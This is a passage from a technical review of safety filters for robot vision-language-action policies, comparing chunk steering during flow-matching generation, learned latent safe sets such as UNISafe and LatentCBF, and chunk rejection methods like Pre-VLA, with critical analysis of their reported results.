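The evidence for the filter is a single demonstration. A real arm controlled by π0, the predecessor of π0.5, had to put a bowl on a plate with a fragile bottle in the way. The arm knocked the bottle over without the filter, but went around it and finished the task when the filter was on. Cui and colleagues do not report the number of trials or any success or collision rates, so the demonstration shows that the method can work but not how often.

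The paper is mostly about a simulated benchmark and reports no results for the filter on it. The benchmark has 60 tasks for physical safety, such as moving around a hand that holds an object, and 15 that test whether a model refuses dangerous instructions. A physical safety episode ends at the first violation, so it counts as a success only if the robot finishes the task without one.

Results from Cui and colleagues suggest that some policies would gain little from any collision filter. They trained π0.5 on collision-free demonstrations from a motion planner. On the easiest tasks with obstacles on the table, the policy succeeded in 58.0% of episodes and collided in 2.7%. The other 39% failed without a collision. They say typical causes are hesitant or oscillating motion that uses up the allotted time, awkward arm positions, and reaching for the wrong object.

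### Flow matching, one step at a time

Steering works on the intermediate stages of a chunk, so it depends on how flow matching produces them. During training, the network receives a mixture of a demonstrated chunk *A*⁰ and random noise *A*¹:

$$A^\tau = (1-\tau)\,A^0 + \tau A^1$$

It learns to predict the direction *A*¹ − *A*⁰ from the mixture, the camera images and the instruction. To generate a new chunk, the software starts with pure noise at τ = 1 and moves against that direction in *N* steps, usually ten:

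$$A^{\tau - 1/N} = A^{\tau} - \frac{1}{N}\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o)$$

Here *v* is the network's prediction and *o* is the observation. If one number in the noise is 0.5 and its value in the right action is 2, the ideal prediction is −1.5. One step then moves the number to 0.65, and ten steps move it to 2. In practice the network predicts a new direction at every step, so it can respond to changes made to the chunk between steps.

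### Steering the chunk as it forms

English and colleagues change the chunk on purpose. After each of the ten steps, their method does the following:

1. It adds up the displacements in the unfinished chunk to predict where the gripper would go.
2. It checks the barrier condition between each pair of consecutive positions, with a 1 cm margin around the obstacle.
3. If any check fails, it computes the smallest change δ to the whole chunk that satisfies all ten conditions, and adds it.
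4. It passes the corrected chunk to the network for the next step.

In the box example, an early correction would push the path to the left. The network would then receive a chunk that already goes left and could fill in the rest of that route, including the return to the target. If a filter makes the correction after generation, the network cannot adjust the rest of the chunk to fit.

The method also corrects the chunk after the last step, when the network can no longer undo the change. This final correction makes the chunk satisfy the constraints, while the earlier ones help the policy produce a coherent motion around them. The published algorithm has no fallback if the solver finds no valid correction.

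*Safe Flow Matching* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had already used barrier functions in flow matching for motion planning, to keep whole trajectories safe for a mobile robot and a seven-joint arm. English and colleagues extend the idea to π0.5, a general policy that works from images and language, without retraining it.

Correcting every intermediate chunk may also do harm. After the first step, the chunk is still mostly noise, so its predicted path is largely random and the correction may respond to a collision that the finished chunk would not cause. Yang, Jang and Han (2026), in *SafeFlowMatcher*, argue that constraining intermediate paths can distort them or trap them near an obstacle. Their planner first generates a path without constraints and then corrects it, enforcing safety only on the path the robot will execute.

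### Steering on SafeLIBERO

English and colleagues tested their method with π0.5 on SafeLIBERO and compared it with AEGIS:

| Suite | Collisions: no guard / AEGIS / steering (%) | Task success: no guard / AEGIS / steering (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial | 84.75 / 24.50 / 23.50 | 59.75 / 73.25 / 76.75 |
| Goal | 76.25 / 18.50 / 11.75 | 54.25 / 75.25 / 87.25 |
| Object | 77.00 / 25.25 / 16.00 | 53.75 / 80.25 / 85.75 |
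| Long | 87.25 / 20.37 / 17.50 | 35.75 / 43.75 / 76.75 |
| **Average** | **81.31 / 22.15 / 17.19** | **50.88 / 68.13 / 81.62** |

Compared with AEGIS, steering lowered the collision rate by 5 percentage points and raised task success by 13.5 points. The gains of 6.3% and 19.8% in the abstract are relative. About three-fifths of the gain in task success comes from the Long suite. English and colleagues explain that an arm doing a long task passes the same obstacle several times, and each correction made after an action is generated pushes the policy further from its training data. The paper does not report how often the arm completed the task without a collision, but the collision and success rates imply at least 64% with steering and at least 46% with AEGIS.

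The comparison is biased towards steering in several ways, though. English and colleagues apparently reused the AEGIS figures from Hu and colleagues' paper, since the two sets are identical. AEGIS had to estimate the obstacle's position from cameras, while the steered policy got it from the simulator. In Agarwal's tests, a gripper-only filter with exact obstacle data had a collision rate about nine points lower than the released AEGIS code, so better obstacle data could explain the whole five-point reduction here.

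Taking the obstacle's outline from the simulator probably explains less of the gain in task success, because Park and colleagues' copy of AEGIS did the same and averaged about 70% task success on the same two levels.

The steered robot seems to have had more time as well. Hu and colleagues stopped episodes after 300 steps, or 550 in the Long suite. With steering, the average exceeded 300 steps in five of the 24 scenarios outside the Long suite and reached 484 in one of them. On the Long suite's Level II tasks, the steered policy succeeded in 72% of episodes and averaged 536 steps over all of them. If the same limit had applied, with failures counted at 550, the successful episodes would have averaged

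$$\frac{536 - 0.28 \times 550}{0.72} \approx 531 \text{ steps}$$

By the same calculation, AEGIS's successful episodes took about 402. So many runs are unlikely to have finished just before the deadline, so the limit was probably longer here too. English and colleagues attribute the long episodes mainly to stretches in which the policy output neutral actions, not to the guidance. Whatever the cause, a robot with extra time can complete tasks that would otherwise count as failures.

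The experiment also can't separate the effect of checking the whole chunk from the effect of correcting it during generation, because the method does both. Separating them would require testing a chunk-level filter that runs after generation on the same episodes, with the same obstacle data and time limit.

Steering did not help in every task. In the Level I task with the milk carton, the steered robot collided in 54% of episodes, compared with 22% under AEGIS, although it completed the task more often (96% against 74%). English and colleagues suspect that their ellipsoid underestimates the clearance some objects need. Like AEGIS, their method guards only the gripper.

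The corrections add little computing time. Each takes less than a millisecond to solve, so ten add less than 10 ms to a policy call, which took 243 ms in Park and colleagues' measurements.

### One barrier for the whole chunk

*Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching* also corrects the chunk during generation, but it combines the conditions for all the positions into a single smooth barrier. The usual formula for such a combination is

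$$h_{\text{all}} = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\ln \sum_{i=1}^{H} e^{-\kappa h_i}$$

This value is always below the smallest *h*ᵢ, by at most ln(*H*)/κ, so if it is positive, every position in the chunk is safe. With ten positions and κ = 200 per metre, this gap adds at most 1.2 cm to the safety margin. A larger κ reduces the gap but makes the barrier change more abruptly.

The method also limits joint velocities and penalises differences between consecutive actions. Its tests used π0 on a real SO-101 arm in more than 150 trials. The arm had to stay out of a defined zone, such as a sphere or the space below a plane just above the table, but it could enter the zone and still complete its task.

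| | Runs without a violation (%) | Task success (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 15.0 | 75.0 |
| Filter after generation | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| Correction during generation | 100.0 | 77.4 |

If the trials were split about evenly, at about 50 per row, the difference in violations between the two guards is far too large to be due to chance, but the nine-point difference in task success could easily be.

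The filter in the comparison did surprisingly badly, with violations in almost a third of its runs. Perception errors can't explain these because the zone's position was known exactly, though poor tuning or a delay in the filter might. The result therefore supports steering as a way to enforce a known zone on a real arm, but it is weaker evidence that filters after generation must do worse.

The project also claims to prove forward invariance "in the denoising time", meaning that once the unfinished chunk satisfies the barrier, it keeps satisfying it through the remaining generation steps. The robot is safe only if it then follows the chunk accurately and the zone is in the right place.

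### When the safe actions form separate groups

The box in the example has a left side and a right side. If a policy has learned to go around both, some of its samples may aim for the middle. Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, prove that this is unavoidable under certain conditions. They use *action hallucination* to mean a generated action that violates a physical constraint. The proof assumes that:

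- the random input *z* comes from an open region in which a continuous path connects any two points, and its probability density is positive almost everywhere there and bounded away from zero on compact subsets, as with Gaussian noise
- for a fixed observation and instruction, the action changes continuously with *z*
- the safe actions in the current state include at least two separate groups, with no continuous path between them that stays safe, and the forbidden actions form a non-empty open set
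- the policy can produce an action in each of two such groups

The policy therefore produces a forbidden action with probability greater than zero. As the input changes gradually from one that leads to a left-hand route to one that leads to a right-hand route, the action also changes gradually, so at some point it has to leave the safe set. Because the forbidden set is open, a small region of inputs around that point also produces forbidden actions, and this region has positive probability.

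This result doesn't say how large the probability is. A second theorem gives a lower bound for Gaussian noise. It assumes that the groups are at least 2*W* apart, that a forbidden band of width *W* surrounds each, and that the action changes by at most *L* per unit of noise within a ball that contains the typical inputs. For two groups that the policy chooses equally often, and a ball large enough to contain practically all the noise, the bound reduces to

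$$P(\text{forbidden}) \ge 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{W}{L}\right) - 1$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *W* is 2 cm and *L* is 20 cm, at least 8% of the samples are forbidden. If *L* is 200 cm, the minimum falls to 0.8%, because the policy switches more sharply between the routes. More training data doesn't remove the problem as long as the assumptions hold. A policy can avoid it by using only one of the routes, or by making a discrete choice between them before it generates the motion.

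Safe chunks are more likely than safe single actions to fall into separate groups. A single small displacement is often safe in every direction, so the safe actions form one group. But Soh and Lim point out that the actions that make *progress*, meaning they are safe and leave the goal reachable in the remaining time, can still split into groups. Going left and going right both make progress, while stopping in front of the box is safe but achieves nothing. A longer chunk fixes more of the route in advance. Soh and Lim argue for this extension informally, without proving it.

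They prove that a policy's chance of completing a task is at most the product of its best chances of making progress at each decision. If the policy chooses 100 actions one at a time, with a 99% chance each, the limit is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. With chunks of ten actions, there are ten decisions. At a 95% chance each, the limit rises to 60%, but if the chance drops to 85% because whole chunks are harder to sample, the limit falls to 20%. This suggests using chunks of intermediate length, or generating a long chunk and running only its beginning.

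The first result doesn't necessarily hold for a guarded policy, because its proof assumes the policy is continuous. The closest safe action jumps from the left side of the box to the right side as the policy's output crosses the middle, which makes the guarded policy discontinuous. But a collision guard still accepts chunks that stop in front of the box, and these lead to safe failures.

### Access and timing

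A filter that runs after generation can treat the policy as a black box. It needs the finished chunk, what its numbers mean, a model of how the robot moves and the position of the obstacle. This lets it work with an ACT policy, which generates the chunk in one pass, or with a policy that runs on another company's server.

Steering requires access to the code that generates the chunk and works only if the policy generates in several steps, but it lets the policy adapt to the correction. The available results favour steering, especially on long tasks, but the comparisons are unequal, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. A guard without access to the generation process can still repair the finished chunk, or reject it and request another.

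Both approaches, as described here, correct a chunk only when the policy produces it, so a moving hazard can make the chunk unsafe while the arm is still running it. A single-step filter could run after either approach and check each action against the latest positions. If the chunk already avoids the obstacle, that filter should rarely have to intervene, though English and colleagues did not test the combination.

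Barrier constraints also require a formula for how far the robot is from a violation. *Learning Safe Flow Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (2026) presents a safeguard that needs only a yes-or-no answer about whether an action is feasible. For a hazard such as a cup about to spill, even that answer may be hard to get reliably from a camera image.

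## UNISafe and LatentCBF: safe sets learned from data

A collision guard can measure the gap to an obstacle, but there is no simple formula for how close an open bag of sweets is to spilling or a stack of blocks is to toppling. A person can tell from a photo whether the sweets have spilled, though, so a guard can learn the constraint from labelled images, along with the set of states from which the robot can still avoid violating it.

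### A world model, a classifier and a value function

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, which relies on a *latent world model*. An encoder compresses the camera images and the gripper's pose into a list of numbers called the latent state *z*, which has about 1,500 entries in the manipulation tests. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. UNISafe can then predict the results of actions before the robot takes them, without a physics simulator or any record of where the objects are.

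A classifier ℓ(*z*) is trained on recordings in which each moment is labelled as failed or not. It returns a negative number for failures and a positive one otherwise. On its own it reacts too late, because a block that has started to fall has not landed yet. The guard therefore also learns a *value function*:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_{a} V(z')\Big\}$$

Here *z*′ is the state the world model predicts after action *a*. *V* is the lowest ℓ the robot will encounter if it chooses the safest action at every step from now on. Suppose ℓ is +1 while the blocks are up and −1 once one has dropped. If a block is tipping and no action can stop it from dropping, ℓ is still +1 but *V* is −1. If the stack is untouched, the robot can hold still, so *V* is +1. The learned safe set consists of the states where *V* is not negative.

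Nobody can solve this equation exactly in 1,500 dimensions. Seo and colleagues approximate it with reinforcement learning inside the world model, which also produces a recovery policy that picks the action with the highest value. At each step the guard then chooses between two actions:

$$a = \begin{cases} \text{nominal action} & \text{if } V(z') > \delta \\ \text{recovery action} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

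where *z*′ is the predicted state after the nominal action and δ is a small margin. The scheme resembles the Simplex architecture, except that the backup controller is itself learned and nobody has verified it. Nakamura and Bajcsy had earlier built this basic version, called LatentSafe, with Lasse Peters.

### UNISafe: unfamiliar states count as failures

A world model can be badly wrong about situations missing from its training data. Seo and colleagues show this with a simulated car that had never driven into one of two forbidden zones. When the model predicted the car entering that zone, the next predicted frame showed the car in a safe spot. A value function trained on these predictions rates driving into the zone as safe.

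UNISafe adds an ensemble of small networks, five in the manipulation tasks, that all predict the next latent state. Each outputs a probability distribution *f*ₖ, and the guard measures how much the distributions disagree:

$$u = H\Big(\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k} f_k\Big) - \tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(f_k)$$

*H* is an entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Subtracting the second term removes randomness that the networks agree on, such as sensor noise. The two terms cancel and *u* is zero when all five networks predict the same spread-out distribution, while *u* is large when each predicts a different narrow one.

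A state reached with *u* above a threshold ε then counts as a failure:

$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\varepsilon - u)\}$$

with κ a positive constant. Because the value function looks ahead, the guard avoids actions that would lead to unfamiliar states several steps later.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε by conformal prediction, which derives it from held-out recordings. For block plucking, they used 100 recordings. In each one, they found the level of *u* that only 5% of the steps exceeded, then set ε to the 96th smallest of these 100 levels. In a version of the car test, raising ε by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%.

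The uncertainty term helps most when examples of failure are scarce. With 1,000 expert drives and 50 random ones, LatentSafe classified 84% of states correctly (averaged over safe and unsafe states) and UNISafe classified 93% correctly. With 500 or more random drives, both reached 97%.

### Fewer dropped blocks, more unfinished tasks

In the main simulated test, a robot arm must pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The episode fails if the middle or top block drops. If time runs out first, Seo and colleagues call the episode an incompletion, which this report calls a safe failure. A harder setting varies the size, weight and friction of the blocks.

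The experiments tested two nominal policies. One was a DreamerV3 policy that learned the task by trial and error, with rewards for progress and penalties for dropped blocks. The other was a diffusion policy trained to imitate 200 safe recordings.

| Setting and policy | Filter | Safe success | Failure | Incompletion | Steps filtered (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, DreamerV3 | none | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0 |
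| | LatentSafe | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7.2 |
| | UNISafe | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 37.7 |
| Normal, diffusion | none | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0 |
| | LatentSafe | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 9.3 |
| | UNISafe | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 37.6 |
| Hard, DreamerV3 | none | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0 |
| | UNISafe | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 40.0 |
| Hard, diffusion | none | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0 |
| | UNISafe | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 21.9 |

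In the normal setting, UNISafe cut the diffusion policy's failures by 29 points, but safe success rose by only 5 points and incompletions rose by 24. With DreamerV3, failures fell by 21 points and safe success rose by two-thirds of that amount.

Seo and colleagues don't analyse this difference, but the training of the two policies suggests a reason. DreamerV3 was trained from many awkward positions, including ones that led to failures. The diffusion policy was trained only on safe recordings, so it had little relevant training once the filter had moved the arm away from the positions in them. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) give the same reason for incompletions with their own filter: the nominal policy has to resume after an intervention without having been trained to do so.

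The filter's training data may also contribute to the extra incompletions. All 3,000 recordings came from the DreamerV3 policy, and without a filter, the world model's error was about 50% higher on the diffusion policy's episodes than on DreamerV3's. But UNISafe intervened in nearly the same share of steps with both policies, so more frequent interventions can't be the cause.

The hard setting is a partial exception, because the diffusion policy's safe success rate rose 21 points with UNISafe while its incompletion rate rose only 6. Without a filter, the policy already timed out in a quarter of episodes. The table shows only net changes, so UNISafe may have turned some of those timeouts into successes while turning dropped blocks into new timeouts.

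LatentSafe made the diffusion policy worse in the normal setting, with more failures and fewer safe successes than no filter at all. In the runs that Seo and colleagues illustrate, it notices the danger late and then responds with abrupt actions whose safety it has overestimated. **A learned guard can therefore cause the failure it was meant to prevent.**

With DreamerV3, a simpler measure of the ensemble's uncertainty that doesn't separate noise from missing knowledge gave a similar failure rate (0.18), but it filtered 51% of steps and left 28% of episodes incomplete.

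Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, in which the robot pulls a block from a tower and places it on top. They replayed the commands from 50 failed runs, in which the tower had collapsed. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe, compared with 82% with LatentSafe. Because the test used only failed runs, it doesn't measure how often the filter would ruin a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

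### When the ensemble agrees on the wrong answer

Cao and Bansal trained their own copies of UNISafe and compared them with a filter they had designed. In one simulated task, a robot arm running a diffusion policy had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When they delayed the camera images or changed the world model's time step, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of all the filters but often left the task unfinished. The disagreement score repeatedly crossed the threshold, so the recovery policy kept taking over and the arm stalled.

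The opposite weakness appeared in a driving test, where a slippery patch made a car travel 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. Because the networks in the ensemble had all learned from the same data, they made the same wrong prediction, and the disagreement score stayed below the threshold until the car crashed.

Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with the state the encoder infers from the next image. When recent errors are larger, it searches a wider region around the predicted state for the lowest value. They tested it by replaying failed runs on a real arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. With delayed images, it prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other filters. The extra search raised computing time from about 17 to 40 ms per step.

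### LatentCBF: correcting part of an action

UNISafe either runs the nominal action unchanged or replaces all of it, which is coarse because the recovery policy ignores the task. Suppose a robot starts to lift an opened bag of Skittles by its closed end, which would spill the sweets. A recovery policy can prevent the spill by never lifting the bag, but the nominal policy then tries the same lift again. A smaller correction would remove the upward part of the motion and let the gripper keep sliding along the table.

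LatentCBF, the filter from *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, makes such corrections by applying a barrier condition to a learned value instead of a distance:

$$Q(z,a) - \epsilon \;\ge\; (1-\gamma)\,\big[\,Q(z,a_{\text{rec}}) - \epsilon\,\big]$$

*Q*(*z*, *a*) estimates how safe the robot can remain after taking action *a*, *a*_rec is the recovery action, and ε here is a small allowance for learning errors. If ε is 0.05, γ is 0.15 and the recovery action scores 0.45, an action must score at least 0.39 to be acceptable. A steep lift that scores 0.20 fails, and a slide that scores 0.41 passes. The filter picks the acceptable action closest to the nominal one.

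This works only if the scores differ between actions well before a failure. The score from a classifier trained on yes-or-no labels tends to jump from one extreme to the other, so almost every action scores equally well until just before a failure. LatentCBF's training therefore blends safe and failed latent states and penalises the classifier if its slope at those blends differs from a small target value. This needs no labels for how close a state is to failure.

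In a simulated driving test, the penalty reduced the largest jump in the classifier's output between two steps from 1.2 to 0.17, with no loss of accuracy. With the penalty, the average steering correction was 45% smaller under the barrier condition than under switching, compared with 13% smaller without the penalty.

The paper also proves an upper limit on the slope of the value function:

$$L_V \le L_\ell \cdot \max\Big\{1,\; \frac{1-d}{1-d\,L_f}\Big\}, \qquad d\,L_f < 1$$

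*L*_V and *L*_ℓ are the steepest slopes of the value function and the classifier, *L*_f is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two nearby states, and *d* is the discount that training applies to later steps. A smooth classifier keeps the value function smooth if the condition on the right holds. With the discount of 0.995 used in training, the condition allows the distance between nearby states to grow by at most about 0.5% per step. Contact can easily break this condition, since two almost identical grasps can end with one bag spilling and the other not. The paper acknowledges that its assumptions may not hold in a learned latent space, so the theorem is more a motivation for the method than a guarantee that the value function will be smooth.

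Even if the value function is smooth, its scores for grasping and dragging the bag are guesses when it trains only on actions from a recovery policy that never grasps the bag. The filter has to compare those actions, so LatentCBF draws half of its imagined training runs from the nominal policy. In a test with a fixed unsafe lift, the version without this mixture made erratic corrections and spilled the sweets in 20% of trials.

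### Sixty attempts to lift a bag of sweets

The main hardware test used a diffusion policy trained on purpose with both unsafe grasps at the closed end of the bag and safe ones at the open end. It started from three positions, with 20 trials each per filter. A stall means that the robot spilled nothing but didn't lift the bag. Each entry gives the percentages of spills, stalls and successes:

| Starting position | No filter | Switching | LatentCBF |
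| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy usually unsafe | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 90 / 10 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Policy usually safe | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Policy mixes both grasps | 85 / 0 / 15 | 0 / 95 / 5 | 0 / 60 / 40 |
| **All** | **62 / 0 / 38** | **0 / 62 / 38** | **0 / 20 / 80** |

Switching prevented every spill, but overall success stayed at 38% because the robot stalled instead. A barrier filter without the slope penalty also had 38% overall success. LatentCBF raised success to 80%, a gain far too large for chance to explain with 60 trials per filter.

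Most of the gain came from one starting position, though, and the policy had already learned a safe way to grasp the bag, so LatentCBF only had to push it towards that grasp. A policy trained only on the unsafe grasp would have had no safe grasp to switch to, so partial corrections might have ended in stalls too.

The filter's speed depends on how it scores candidate actions. LatentCBF samples actions from a mix of the nominal and recovery policies and scores each directly with *Q*, which took 9.6 ms for 7,600 candidates. Scoring took 115 ms for only 30 candidates when each was run through the world model first, and 50 candidates exceeded the memory of a 48 GB graphics card. If no candidate passes, the robot executes the recovery action.

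### A learned correction for a robot hand

A barrier condition isn't the only alternative to switching. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, trained a network to add a correction δ to every action of a 16-joint robot hand. The hand has to turn and shift an object into one pose after another without dropping it. For each step in which it keeps hold of the object, the network receives the reward

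$$r = \frac{1}{1 + w\,\|\delta\|^2/16}$$

The reward is highest when the filter makes no correction, and an operator can choose the weight *w* at run time. A low *w* makes the filter more cautious. Training used a physics simulator, without a learned world model.

In simulation with a rubber duck, this filter did better than the other two kinds:

| Filter | Goals reached (%) | Drops (% of goals) |
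| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.1 | 9.1 |
| Switching | 79.3 | 8.2 |
| Barrier condition | 82.0 | 4.8 |
| Learned correction | 91.3 | 4.5 |

The barrier row shows the setting whose drop rate was closest to the learned correction's. A milder setting reached 87.4% of goals with a 6.6% drop rate.

On a real hand that received the object's pose from motion capture, the correction reduced drops from 16 to 4 over 1,200 goals and lowered the share of goals reached from 95.2% to 91.5%. Under a stricter tolerance of 1 cm and 0.2 radians, that share fell more, from 75.6% to 67.2%. The filter was less effective when the hand relied on a wrist camera, reducing drops from 88 to 46. Of those 46 drops, 40 involved a wineglass that the policy often dropped even without the filter.

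### TAIL-Safe: climbing back into the safe set

UNISafe and LatentCBF estimate whether *some* sequence of actions can still avoid failure. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) instead estimates whether the nominal policy will complete the task if it starts with a given action, so its safe set consists of state-action pairs.

To collect failures without risking the robot, they photograph the workspace and build a *digital twin*, a realistic 3D copy, in about 20 minutes. In the twin they run the policy around 500 times per task, with objects moved by up to 5 cm and turned by up to 30 degrees. About 40% of the runs fail. A small network combines three scores into one number *h*: whether the object is visible, whether it looks familiar, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it. Working backwards from the end of each run, the training target is

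$$y_t = \min\big(h_t,\; 0.99\,y_{t+1}\big)$$

with a final value of +1 for success and −1 for failure. One bad moment therefore lowers the value of everything that led up to it.

At run time, if the value *Q* of the proposed action is negative, the guard changes the action in small steps in the direction that raises *Q* fastest. It stops when *Q* is no longer negative, or after ten steps. This works only if *Q* has a usable slope, and LatentCBF has the same problem with classifiers. Ahmed and Begum found that a plain safe-or-unsafe classifier was almost flat in 97.4% of the unsafe cases, and climbing it produced a safe action only 6.9% of the time. They therefore trained *Q* to peak at actions from successful runs and fall off smoothly around them. This raised recovery to 100%, but they judged recovery with their own *Q* function, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the real robot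 would recover.

The task results are better evidence. On a real arm that picked up sweets or moved them to a bowl, success rose from 20–25% to 100%, with 50 runs per condition. The exact counts are uncertain because 25% of 50 isn't a whole number. Even 50 successes in 50 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%. The disturbances stayed within the range the guard had trained on, and Ahmed and Begum show that the guard fails when objects lie far outside that range. The twin also slightly overestimated success, predicting it for 8% of the real grasp failures.

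### What a learned safe set promises

AEGIS's proof holds if its ellipsoids enclose the objects, but the learned guards have no comparable proof of safety on the robot. For UNISafe, a positive *V* means that a network trained on imagined futures predicts that the robot will avoid states resembling the labelled failures. If people labelled only spilled sweets as failures, a torn bag that hasn't spilled counts as safe. In TAIL-Safe, "safe" means that the policy will probably complete the task, so an arm that knocks over a nearby cup on the way to a successful grasp could still score well.

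Seo and colleagues calibrate their threshold to guarantee that, in at least 95% of new recordings from the same source as the training data, the filter will flag no more than 5% of steps as unfamiliar. This limits false alarms on familiar data, but not how many dangerous steps the filter misses. The guarantee also may not hold once the filter intervenes, because the episode may no longer resemble the recordings.

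Cao and Bansal prove a similar bound for their filter. With their simulation settings, in at least 95% of comparable episodes of *T* steps, the share of steps in which the prediction error exceeds the allowed radius is at most

$$0.2 + 0.1 + \frac{17}{T}$$

For a 100-step episode, that is 47%. The bound applies to prediction errors, so it doesn't limit how many vases are toppled.

Seo and colleagues also describe a fallback for when the guard becomes unreliable. The robot halts and asks a person for help if even the recovery action leads to disagreement above ε. In the Jenga set-up, the robot kept working when the target block changed colour but halted when the scene looked very different from the training images. This rule would not have stopped the car on Cao and Bansal's slippery patch, where the networks agreed on a wrong prediction.

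## Pre-VLA and WAtcher: rejecting a proposed chunk before it runs

Pre-VLA and WAtcher, both from 2026, score a whole chunk before the robot executes any of it and reject it if the score is bad. They never alter the chunk, unlike guards that steer it during generation.

After rejecting a chunk, Pre-VLA has the policy generate another from the same state. WAtcher first moves the arm back a little, then has the policy generate a new chunk. It stops the robot after three rejections in a row.

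### When another draw helps

Suppose each chunk is acceptable with probability *q*, independently of the others, and the guard always recognises an acceptable one. The probability of finding one within *K* draws is

$$1-(1-q)^K$$

With *q* = 0.6 and five draws, this is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. Even with *q* = 0.3 it is 83%.

But draws from the same camera image often share an error. Suppose the policy mistakes a bottle for the target in 40% of situations, so every chunk reaches for the bottle, and in the other 60% every chunk is fine. The average *q* is still 0.6, but five draws now include an acceptable chunk only 60% of the time, the same as one draw.

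*RoboMonkey* (2025) reports that the error of the best action keeps falling as a policy samples more actions, if a perfect verifier picks it. *PlanDiv* (2026) found a limit to this on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot follows a series of instructions. Increasing the candidates from one to four added 0.15 to 0.21 completed tasks on average, but increasing them from four to eight added 0.06 to 0.07. A selector that always picked a successful candidate when there was one would have recovered 41.6% of the cases in which the first candidate failed.

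*PlanDiv* therefore draws each candidate from a different approach to the task. If the approach the policy samples most often works 2% of the time and another works 50% of the time, five draws of the first have a 10% chance of including a success, while one draw of each has a 51% chance.

### Pre-VLA: two scores for each chunk

*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring network that takes the instruction, the camera images, the robot's state and a proposed chunk of five actions as input. The network outputs a *safety confidence* between 0 and 1 and an estimated *advantage*, which is how much better or worse off than expected the chunk should leave the robot.

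The training labels come from reinforcement learning. A critic network *V* estimates how much reward the robot can still collect from a state *x*, and the advantage of a chunk of *K* actions is

$$A = \sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^K H\,V(x_{t+K}) - V(x_t)$$

where *r* is the reward at each step and γ = 0.99. *H* is 0 if the arm has a collision or drops an object during the chunk, and 1 otherwise. If *V* rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and there is no reward on the way, the advantage is 0.95 × 0.7 − 0.6, or about 0.07. A collision removes the middle term, and the advantage falls to −0.6.

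Sun and colleagues also penalise chunks that end within 20 steps before a failure, because the damage often appears only later. They then standardise the advantages within each task and label a chunk valid if it scores at least −0.21, or about a fifth of a standard deviation below the task's average. The label therefore reflects both safety and progress, so a harmless chunk that makes no progress can be labelled invalid.

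A chunk passes if its safety confidence is at least 0.275. Otherwise the policy samples another, up to five in total. If all five fail, the robot runs the one with the highest estimated advantage. The robot therefore keeps moving even when the guard has rejected every option, though Sun and colleagues call this a safe fallback. The guard is off for the first 20 steps of an episode.

On held-out data, the network passed 2.0% of invalid chunks and rejected 4.9% of valid ones. The same critic labeled this data, so these rates measure how closely the network matches the critic's judgment, which may be wrong.

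### Higher success from a weak starting point

Sun and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes per LIBERO suite with the policy RynnVLA-002:

| Suite | Task success, without → with Pre-VLA (%) | Draws per decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial | 39.48 → 45.66 | 2.00 |
| Object | 1.14 → 3.95 | 1.37 |
| Goal | 72.25 → 81.26 | 1.42 |
| Long | 10.29 → 19.61 | 1.28 |
| **Average** | **30.79 → 37.62** | **1.52** |

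The gain is far too large to be due to chance, but the policy's success rate without Pre-VLA was unusually low. *Beyond Which* (2026) lists LIBERO averages of 94 to 98% for seven recent policies, including π0.5. Sun and colleagues attribute the low rate to how the policy's training data was cleaned. On six tasks where the policy already did well, Pre-VLA raised success from 86.51% to 90.72%, so it also helps when the policy is already strong.

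Results on the Object suite suggest that the scorer misses many errors. With an average of 1.37 draws per decision, the scorer must have accepted the first chunk in at least 63% of decisions, yet the robot failed in 96% of episodes.

As a control, Sun and colleagues picked one of the sampled chunks at random, and success stayed near the baseline. This is expected because a random pick from independent draws has the same distribution as a single draw, as Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*.

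More importantly, Sun and colleagues report no collision counts for these episodes. The results therefore show that rejecting chunks helps the robot finish tasks, but not that it finishes them more safely.

### A 184 ms check at 20 commands a second

Scoring one chunk takes 183.9 ms on average. LIBERO robots execute 20 commands a second, so each check takes nearly four control steps, and an approved chunk runs for only five steps.

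Total computing time rises from 614 to 1,098 ms per step. If a step means one decision about five actions, a robot that waits for each decision would move for 250 ms and then stand still for 1.1 seconds. A hazard moving at 50 mm/s, the speed in Agarwal's tests, covers 55 mm in that pause. The simulator pauses during computation, so the success rates don't reflect this delay. Sun and colleagues consider a decision time below one second fast enough for most tasks, but that holds only where the robot can pause without harm.

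The paper attributes the extra time mainly to additional sampling, but by its own figures, the 1.52 checks per decision take about 280 ms, more than half of the increase.

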